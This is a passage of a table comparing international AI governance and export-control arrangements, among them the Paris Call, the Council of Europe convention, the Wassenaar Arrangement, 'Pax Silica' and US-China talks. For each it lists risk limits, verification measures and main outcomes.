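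| Paris Call, 2026 | No common risk limits | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Promises to share alerts about serious incidents |
| G7 and OECD | None agreed | Company reports without audits | A voluntary reporting framework |
| Council of Europe convention | None agreed | Parties report to one another | Binding duties to assess and reduce risks |
| Network of AI safety institutes | None agreed | Joint tests of models, with no checks on chips | Shared testing methods |
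| International AI Safety Report | None recommended | Discussed hardware checks in 2025 | A common scientific account |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Agreed a speed limit for exported computers, which members enforce | Recommended assurances from buyers | A common control list |
| Smaller export-control groups | Aligned controls on chipmaking equipment; no training threshold | Each country enforces its own rules | Tighter limits on China's chip production |
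| Pax Silica | None agreed | Planned records of chip shipments | A pilot due to begin in Panama |
| United States and China | None agreed | None agreed | A dialogue, an incident channel and a pledge on human control |
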